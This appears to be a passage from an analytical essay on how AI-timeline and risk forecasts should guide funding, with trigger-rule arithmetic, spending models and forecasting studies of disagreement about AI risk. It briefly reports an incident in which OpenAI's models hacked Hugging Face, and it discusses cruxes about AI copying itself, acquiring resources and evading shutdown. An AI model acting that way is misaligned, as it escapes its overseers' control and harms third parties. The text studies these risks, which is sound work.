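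Competitors are the hardest part of staged commitments, because a careful developer that stops while a careless one continues may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes it easier for companies to sign, but each promise then depends on how the least careful serious competitor behaves, and the company itself judges how close that competitor is. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that the clause would not matter soon, because the few developers likely to build the next leading models had shown interest in such commitments. For the longer term, he thought that only regulation, and probably international coordination, would keep the risks low.

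Such a promise is appealing partly because people can agree to it without agreeing on timelines, as with the similar proposal for lawmakers. It also gives a company a deadline to plan towards. But Karnofsky described the approach as experimental and warned that it might not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. He also thought it unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents, where people may do better to respond to problems as they notice them. Companies have since revised their policies, and some thresholds have proved hard to interpret.

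### A trigger rule for the two programmes

A funder can use the same structure to move effort. In the two-programme example, the funder has a credence of 0.4 in short timelines and is running the long-horizon programme. If p is the funder's current credence, the near-term programme's advantage is

(10p + 3(1 − p)) − (2p + 12(1 − p)) = 17p − 9

which is positive above the threshold of 0.53 found earlier. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to reach it. The funder's odds on short timelines are now 2 to 3, and at the threshold they are 9 to 8. The evidence must multiply the odds by 1.7, so it has to be about 1.7 times as likely to appear if timelines are short as if they are long.

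Switching usually loses some value, since projects stop half-finished and staff have to learn new work. If a switch loses 1 unit, the funder should switch only when 17p − 9 is greater than 1, which requires a credence above about 0.59. Reaching that from 0.4 takes evidence about 2.1 times as likely under short timelines as under long ones. After switching, the funder should return only when p falls below 0.47. Between 0.47 and 0.59 it should keep running its current programme, so two funders with identical beliefs can both be right to run different programmes.

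Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, found the same pattern for firms that enter and leave a market as prices fluctuate. A firm should enter at a higher price than the one at which it should leave, and the gap is significant even when the costs of moving are small. The gap is wider than those costs alone would justify because a firm that waits may soon learn that moving would have been a mistake. By the same reasoning, a funder who expects better evidence soon should require more than 0.59 before switching, provided that near-term work would be just as useful after the delay.

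That condition fails if timelines are short. The longer the funder waits, the less near-term work can achieve, and the surer the funder has to be before it is worth starting:

| Near-term payoff still available if timelines are short | Threshold if switching is free | Threshold if switching costs 1 | Strength of evidence needed from 0.4, with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 2.1 |
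| 8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 15 |

Once the near-term programme has lost half of its payoff in the short case, the threshold is 75% even with free switching. A "short" reading from the 80% signal gives a probability of only 73%, so the signal was worth nothing when it came late. A useful rule therefore has to trigger on early signs, and it will produce some false alarms. With the 80% signal, 27% of "short" readings would be wrong.

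Preparation makes the rule worth more. Suppose that when the signal arrives, near-term work could still yield 8 in the short case, but a funder with no plan would take so long to recruit staff and find projects that the payoff would fall to 5. The signal would be worthless to that funder, who would stay with the long-horizon programme and expect 8.0. A funder who had already chosen projects and lined up staff could switch immediately and expect 8.4 after the cost of switching, so it could spend up to 0.4 on the preparations.

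This funder can also do better than one who starts nothing until the signal arrives. Waiting avoids the loss from switching, which averages 0.44, but delays the long-horizon programme. Starting at once and switching if necessary is better if the delay would take more than about 0.9 off the 12 units that the programme would yield when timelines are long. In this example, a staged commitment can therefore beat both waiting and sticking to present beliefs, but the margins are modest and would vanish if the signal were much weaker.

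A funder that already divides its effort can move gradually. Under the square-root returns used earlier for mixed portfolios, the best near-term share rises from 24% at a credence of 0.4 to 47% at 0.53. The funder could publish a schedule of shares instead of a single threshold, so that a small error in reading the evidence would cause only a small error in the allocation.

### OpenAI's task figures as an indicator

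One candidate indicator for a rule of this kind is the share of research tasks that AI agents at a leading developer complete on their own, because automated AI research is both one of Karnofsky's tripwires and the main way many forecasters expect timelines to shorten. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In September, the company had said that it had an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028.

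These figures describe real work, and OpenAI has updated them within months. The company also argues that governments should require AI developers to publish such indicators. But a funder has to ask how much more likely the rise was if timelines are short than if they are long. Suppose that in March the funder had put the chance of a rise this large by October at 60% if timelines were short and 30% if they were long. The result would lift its credence in short timelines from 0.4 to 0.57, enough to switch if switching were free but not if it cost 1. If the funder had instead put the chance at 45% for long timelines, its credence would reach only 0.47. A funder that chooses these probabilities after seeing the result can therefore justify either decision.

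There are good reasons not to treat the rise as stronger evidence than that. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If people learn to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. The average also covers a wide range of success rates, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

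More seriously, the figures could miss the most important change, which is agents starting to supply important ideas. If agents completed nearly every well-defined task but people still supplied all the important ideas, progress might speed up only a little. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some described developing ideas with the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. If the shift in pretraining continues, it may be better evidence about timelines than the completion rate, although it rests on researchers' recollections. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour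 research tasks* adds that agents remain weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, and that the growth in measurable research activity does not establish that science is advancing faster.

The success rate a trigger requires also matters. A trigger set at 50% success on two-to-four-hour tasks would be about to fire. Naam applies an 80% standard to the same data and calculates that agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Both standards are reasonable. The lower one suits work where a researcher can check and repeat failed tasks, while the higher one reflects the reliability an agent needs to run a project alone. A funder that had not fixed the standard in advance could cite the same report to justify opposite decisions.

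Outside evaluators can check one company's figures, but this is getting harder. In METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend a mixture of signposts for such cases. A funder might combine the completion rate on the longest tasks with evidence about where the main ideas come from and an outside estimate of how fast models are improving. It could start preparing when one signpost moved and switch when a second confirmed the change.

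### Organisations that have moved effort

If-then commitments have already shifted resources before any trigger was met, which is the planning benefit Karnofsky hoped for. Anthropic promised specific safeguards for models at a level it calls ASL-3, and said its security, interpretability and other teams then had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of finishing those safeguards in time.

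The time OpenAI's researchers documented spending on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, through new hiring and transfers from other work. Growth picked up significantly after the company responded to the July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face. The incident was a clear enough signal to change priorities, but it was a failure that had already happened.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours changed its strategy because its expected timelines for AGI had shortened. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while also advising people on many others. In March 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would put its proactive effort into AGI. It thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It would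 do little or no research on careers in unrelated fields, but would keep its existing articles available and go ahead with a nearly finished career guide. It described the change as a bet that might fail.

80,000 Hours set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach again, which is sensible for an organisation that has just put effort into switching. It also planned to identify signs that the new strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI, but the announcement gave no figures. A reader posting as untanglerfish asked for a more specific promise: 80,000 Hours should return to its broader work if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people who work on other problems that the change was reversible. However, unless investment fell first, 80,000 Hours would still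 follow its new strategy for about five years before a missed benchmark could trigger a return.

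## How much better estimates would change the allocation of effort

People who want to learn first expect better estimates to change where much of the effort goes, while those who would act now, or split their effort between learning and acting, expect most of the same work to be worth doing whatever the estimates turn out to be. Researchers can test this by finding the best plan under each set of beliefs and calculating how much a funder loses by following the plan for the wrong set.

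### What accurate timelines were worth in 2022

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) makes this comparison for a funder of AI risk work who is undecided between two forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The medium forecast came from users of the prediction site Metaculus.

| Forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
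| Short | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Medium | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Cook measured success as the probability that AGI goes well, with a small discount for later years. Each credence in the short forecast has a best spending schedule. For a funder whose credence had changed, Cook compared the old schedule with the new one, judging both by the new credence.

In the summary, Cook puts the gain at 40% for a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and at 20% for the reverse. In the worked examples, however, the gain is larger for the move from the short forecast to the medium one. These examples cover two models, one of a funder who spends money and one of a community that builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them up on direct work.

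| Change of mind | Success with old schedule | Success with new schedule | Gain, as Cook gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: medium to short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money: short to medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity: medium to short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity: short to medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

In the discussion, as in the examples, Cook finds the largest gains for people who are mistakenly very confident in short timelines, especially if alignment is hard. The examples assume medium difficulty, so the summary might differ because it assumes another level, but Cook more probably swapped the two directions in the summary. If so, expecting AGI too soon is the worse mistake, because the funder spends money early that would otherwise have grown.

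The funder gained little or nothing when its credence shifted by less than 10 percentage points, or when it moved from 40% to 60%.

The large gains also overstate what a study is worth before its result is known, because they assume someone who was almost certain of one forecast and then correctly switched to another. On the money model's figures, a funder who is 95% sure of the medium forecast has a 5% chance of adding 0.035 to the probability of success by learning which forecast to use. The expected gain is 0.00175, or about 1% of the probability the funder could expect without the study. A funder who finds the forecasts equally likely, and can follow only one of the two schedules, would raise the expected probability of success from 0.175 to 0.1925, a gain of 10%. The gain would be smaller if the funder could follow an intermediate schedule.

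### The spending model behind the figures

Cook's figures come from a model that Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, had published two months earlier. A single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Returns diminish steeply: doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

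U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the probability of success if it does, and d is the discount rate, which they set at 2% a year.

Cook and Corlouer varied the timelines and the difficulty. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately was 25%, 10% and 4%. The table gives the approximate share of its money the funder should have spent each year until 2030, with a range where they report more than one figure.

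| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is distant. With decades available, a funder facing a hard problem can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. So a funder who learned from a study only that alignment was hard would also need to know something about timelines to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

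Funders at the time were spending at most about 3% a year, less than every figure in the table, so they could have known to spend faster without settling either question. Cook made the same point about timelines. The forecast mainly affected how much faster they should spend. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the probability of success by 39% with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a 2050 median and a hard problem.

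These numbers are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism movement, which funded much of this work, had $32.3 billion available. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Their estimate that the money was growing by 20% a year was based on the same wealth. In one set of runs, halving the starting money lowered the probability of success from 0.317 to 0.219, a larger proportional loss than a funder had from following the wrong forecast in Cook's examples. The Metaculus median they used was 2040, which is later than many informed forecasters now expect. Between a quarter and a half of the probability in Cook's short forecast was on years that have already passed.

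The structure of the model is open to doubt too. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It leaves out safety research that others fund, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. A reviewer thought it a good starting point for someone who controls the whole budget, but said its mistakes made the numbers unreliable. One mistake made the value of spending after a last-minute warning of AGI depend on the unit in which the model counted money. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending. The model's most striking result on warnings, a 56% gain in success from a year's notice, is harder to defend.

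*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used an earlier, simpler model, in which the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even on aggressive timelines. Cook later reran the newer model with nearly all its inputs uncertain. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Allowing for this uncertainty removed most of the range between 5% and 35%.

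### Why moderate errors cost little

The two-programme funder shows why Cook's small shifts in credence mattered so little. Under the square-root returns used earlier, a funder with a credence of 0.4 in short timelines gives 24% of its effort to near-term work. Suppose it keeps that mixture although a different credence would have been right:

| Correct credence in short timelines | Best near-term share | Loss from keeping 24% |
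|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 24% | 0 |
| 50% | 41% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 61% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 51% |

A 10-point error in the estimate moves the best share of effort by 12 to 17 points but lowers the expected payoff by less than 2%. Near the best mixture, moving a little effort from one programme to the other loses about as much as it gains, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Better estimates can therefore change the allocation considerably without changing the result much. The exception is a very large error, such as preparing mostly for late AI when AI is certain to come soon.

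Newer models focus more on an AI developer's computing power than on a charity's money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator divides that power among AI research, safety research and serving customers. With square-root returns and no binding limits, each use gets a share proportional to the square of its value coefficient, the same rule that gave the funder its 24%. Suppose a developer divides its computing power equally between two uses, then learns that one is twice as valuable per unit of output as it had thought. The best share for that use rises from 50% to 80%, but the equal split would have lost only 5% of the achievable value. If the estimate had been wrong by a factor of ten, the loss would be 23%.

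The model also favours doing safety research early relative to serving customers. That conclusion could reverse only if safety research became more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period of rapid AI progress. The regulator would need only good reason to think the increase will stay below that figure, not a precise forecast.

The productivity of safety research is also the main unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which examines how fast AI should advance. In the paper, the same computing power advances AI and builds safety knowledge. A month's pause is worth more if safety research is productive, so evidence about productivity could change how long developers should wait even if it left timelines just as uncertain.

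### A ceiling on the gain from knowing the answer

Researchers may also be unsure what kind of system they will have to align. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that they need not wait to find out. He was defending work on aligning AGI built with existing methods, though many details of such a system were then unknown.

In the extreme case, each possibility needs a different approach, and work on one is useless for the others. A researcher who doesn't know which possibility is true can work on the most likely one, and that work will be useful with probability p_max, whereas a researcher who knows will certainly do useful work. Knowing therefore multiplies expected progress by at most 1/p_max. With four possibilities at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the limit is 1/0.4, or 2.5. With only two possibilities, the limit is never more than 2.

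A commenter thought the limit should depend on the least likely possibility, because they assumed that researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities. If the 10% possibility turns out to be true, only a tenth of the effort has gone into the right approach, and knowing the answer beforehand would have multiplied the effort on that approach by ten.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Christiano compared expected progress, and he agreed that an unlucky researcher might achieve far less than one who had known what to work on. The commenter's factor of ten applies only in the least likely case. On average, a proportional split puts 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 of the effort into the right approach, compared with 0.40 for concentrating on the most likely one. If each unit of effort achieves as much as the last, the proportional split is a worse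 plan, and part of the gain from information comes from correcting that mistake.

The commenter replied that a group of researchers would still spread out to reduce risk. Spreading out is also better on average if returns diminish. With square-root returns, the best split achieves √0.30, or 55%, of what researchers could do if they knew the answer, so knowing it would multiply their progress by only 1.8. With the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model, the proportional split is best.

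Perfect information raises the two-programme funder's expected payoff from 8.0 to 11.2, a factor of 1.4. Christiano's limit is a factor of about 1.67, because the more likely state has a probability of 0.6. The funder gains less than the limit partly because each programme does some good in the other state.

However, the limit assumes that success is equally valuable whichever possibility is true. That may not hold for timelines, where work can do more good in some scenarios than in others. Suppose one possibility has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, but work on the second does nine times as much good if it is needed. Working on either one then has an expected value of 0.9. Knowing which is true doubles this to 1.8, whereas Christiano's formula would allow a gain of only 11%.

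The limit also applies to progress towards a fixed goal, and some discoveries would change the goal. Christiano thought strong evidence that nobody could align AGI built with existing methods would be extremely important. In that case, developers could not expect to solve the problem quickly after building such a system, so people would have to coordinate to avoid disaster. This fits the argument for studying alignment difficulty first, which holds that the most valuable finding would be a reason not to build the system.

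### Equal averages with different values of information

A single probability of catastrophe does not show how much a funder could gain by learning more. Bates raised this problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to a contest run by FTX's charitable fund. Bates divided the path to a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI into six steps and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

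Bates then drew one answer for each step at random, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were above 50%. Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that very low values strongly influence.

Readers objected to that average. If one coin lands heads 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, someone who picks a coin blindly should put the chance of heads at 50%, the ordinary average. The ordinary average of Bates's products is about 9.6%. Bates also drew the answer for each step separately, which splits up the answers of people who are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. When Bates instead multiplied each person's own six answers, the ordinary average was about 17%. The survey is therefore poor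 support for a risk as low as 1.6%.

Bates's advice to funders, to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, depends on the spread of possible risks rather than on that figure. During the discussion, a reader asked how an even chance of a 1% or a 99% risk differed from an even chance of a 27% or a 73% risk. Both average 50%, so they are the same for a simple bet on catastrophe.

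Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy a measure that costs 20 and completely removes the risk of losing something worth 100. The measure is worth buying if the risk is above 20%. At an average risk of 50%, the buyer should take it, since doing nothing has an expected loss of 50.

| What the buyer would learn | Loss without the measure | Best choice | Saved by knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 1% | 1 | do not buy | 19 |
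| Risk is 99% | 99 | buy | 0 |
| Risk is 27% | 27 | buy | 0 |
| Risk is 73% | 73 | buy | 0 |

In the first pair, the buyer has an even chance of saving 19, so the information is worth 9.5. In the second pair it is worth nothing, because the buyer would take the measure either way. A wide spread does not by itself make the information valuable. If the measure cost 0.5, the buyer would take it even at a risk of 1%, so the information would be worth nothing in both pairs.

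The spread must also reflect something people can find out. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Looking at the other three sides would reveal the exact chance, but not how the die will land.

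Bates gave a similar example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder says the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. The owner can find out who did it, then replace the wiring if it was that electrician or drop the expensive insurance if it wasn't. The spread of estimates in a survey is harder to interpret. If respondents disagree about a fact that researchers could establish, a study might separate the high-risk cases from the low-risk ones. Bates picked out whether people could contain a hostile AI as the most useful question of this kind. If respondents differ only in temperament, there is no comparable fact to establish.

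### Risks that effort cannot move

The protection example assumes that the measure works equally well at any level of risk. At 1% there is little risk to remove, while a risk of 99% may mean that the problem is too hard for any affordable measure. If the measure only lowered a 99% risk to 89%, it would save 10 for a price of 20. It would then not be worth buying at either extreme, so learning which extreme is real would again be worth nothing.

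This objection follows from the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model. On the standard form of that curve, a small amount of extra preparation changes the risk in proportion to r(1 − r), where r is the current risk. The same preparation therefore reduces the risk about twenty times as much at 27% or 73% as at 1% or 99%. If the curve has this form, funders of safety research can reduce the risk much less in the case with the wider spread.

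But a funder or government may have other options. Not building the system can reduce a 99% risk even if research cannot. The information would then be very valuable for choosing between research and a halt, even though it would be worthless for choosing between research programmes.

What people value can matter more to the decision to build than a better estimate of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates when a benevolent planner would accept transformative AI. The planner accepts a risk of extinction below 0.28% if all of it comes when AI takes over, or below 1.2% if nearly all of it comes fifty years later because people can no longer correct the AI. Bostrom's simplest calculation, which counts only people now alive, favours launching over never launching at any risk below about 97%.

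Someone who accepts either calculation would make the same choice whether the risk was 5% or 25%, so a study that settled which figure was right would have no value for that choice. The planner with the 0.28% limit would value only evidence that might bring the estimate below that limit. Such evidence is conceivable, since about a third of Bates's products were under 1%, but it would have to be far more precise than a survey of opinion can be.

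## Whether evidence can settle the disagreement in time

Better estimates can change a decision only if people revise their views when the evidence arrives. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, examined whether they would. It paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to spend eight weeks debating it and looking for evidence that would change their minds, a method called adversarial collaboration.

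### Eight weeks of debate

FRI had run a larger tournament in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events in many fields, was 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk.

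The 2023 project therefore had fewer participants and required more work from each. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and a concerned group of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

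Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

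Even the small changes in participants' estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Scientists who try adversarial collaboration seldom convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

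### Events that would change people's minds

Participants and moderators collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning events that could happen by 2030 and would change someone's estimate of the risk. Every two weeks the researchers turned about eleven of the best ideas into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four that looked especially promising. They estimated how likely the event was and what the risk would be if it happened, and the researchers calculated what the risk would be if it did not.

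The table shows three of the highest-ranked cruxes for each group, with that group's median answers. The medians in each row can come from different people, so they don't always average out to the group's overall estimate.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% |
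| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Concerned | Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Sceptical | The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Sceptical | Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
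| Sceptical | AI is found to have swung an election on its own | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |

The top crux for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had appeared. That is a sensible way to learn, but it does little to help a funder choose a study, because it doesn't specify what that information would be.

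Otherwise, the two lists hardly overlap. The concerned group wanted to know about progress on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. If AI caused two disasters with large and rising death tolls, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to only 1.3%. No single event on the list would bring the two medians together.

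Some popular indicators had no value for the median member of either group. These included US economic growth averaging 4% a year, a law requiring tests before deployment, and AI systems writing published review articles and bestselling apps without help.

### The best shared crux

The question that most narrowed the disagreement between the groups was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

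Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two forecasts of the finding into a single probability of about 22% and calculated an expected gap of 21.5 points (the rounded figures in the table give 21.7). The best shared crux would therefore remove about 5% of the pair's disagreement.

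Even this depends on whose forecast of the finding is right. With Blake's forecast of 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, but with Yael's 31.5% it stays at 22.7. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to change their estimates in a particular direction, because they would already have made that change, so Yael doesn't expect to become less worried. The two converge under Blake's forecast because Blake is more confident than Yael that the evaluators will find nothing.

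Any convergence would also come late. A finding of dangerous abilities would widen this pair's disagreement, so their views can converge only as the years to the end of 2030 pass without one. If Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, AI may transform the world before evidence on this crux could bring anyone into agreement.

Participants also disagreed about which way the evidence pointed. Some in the concerned group would have found it reassuring that evaluators could detect such abilities in time. A sceptic objected that models might have the three abilities in only a very weak form. With any trigger based on capability tests, people may disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

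The cruxes were also weak for other reasons. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, so sceptics' expected changes have to be small. The cruxes concerned events by 2030, whereas the risk estimates ran to 2100. And the researchers asked about each event separately, although several alarming events together might move a sceptic much further than any one of them.

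### Agreement about powerful AI

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Better forecasts of when such AI will arrive would therefore do little to narrow their disagreement. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

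The concerned group put the chance of a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon severe harm could happen and whether it would extend to extinction.

The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which assumptions are the better guide to the rest of the century.

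People can sometimes agree on what to do without settling their disagreement about the risk. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Further evidence about which figure is right would have no value for people who share that view.

### What a more informative question is worth

The cruxes might have been weak because nobody had found the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way of finding them. In interviews, 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters each named plausible events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Later events could depend on earlier ones, so each interview formed a branching tree.

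The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would have frozen assets affecting at least 1% of its population for over a year, kept at least 5% of voters out of a national election, or restricted people's lives in similar ways. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk.

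The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular prediction platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

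The platform questions were a weak comparison, because people usually choose them for being interesting in themselves rather than for what they reveal about extinction. The best platform question removed 0.28% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, while the question about frozen assets and elections, the best that resolves by 2030, removed 3.55%. Interviews seem to be a good way to find better questions, but even those left nearly all of the uncertainty.

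These percentages measure changes in belief. Let p be a person's present estimate of the risk and c the chance they give to the event, and let p₁ and p₀ be their estimates if it does or does not happen. FRI's measure is

value of information = H(p) − [c · H(p₁) + (1 − c) · H(p₀)]

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is a standard measure of uncertainty. Dividing the result by H(p), the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, gives the percentage. This is the communication engineers' measure that Howard criticised for ignoring what is at stake. Neither FRI study asked for the acts and payoffs that decision analysis needs.

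The difference can be large. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples that are about as informative as a typical participant's best crux. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of errors, that wrongly continuing AI development loses 1,000 units and wrongly halting it loses 10. Halting is then better when the risk is above about 1%.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 25% | 1% |
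| Estimate if the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of uncertainty removed | about 5% | about 9% |
| Value for the decision to halt | 0 | 4.7 |
| Value of certainty for that decision | 7.5 | 9.9 |

The concerned participant would halt whatever the information showed, so it is worth nothing to them. For the sceptic, who starts almost exactly at the threshold, it is worth nearly half as much as certainty would be.

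The figures are also people's own predictions of how much they would update, and people may be wrong about what will persuade them. McCaslin and colleagues proposed checking, as the questions resolve from 2030, whether forecasters update as much as they said they would.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

Most of the 2023 cruxes remain open until 2030, but some events already bear on them. The July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face resembles part of what the shutdown question describes. It does not settle the question, because an evaluator has to conclude that models can do all three things outside a laboratory.

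Participants also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's models began answering long-standing open questions one after another once the company upgraded an internal model. Yet participants had said that such a success, though they thought it unlikely, would hardly change their estimates of the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe. The median concerned participant would remain at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%.

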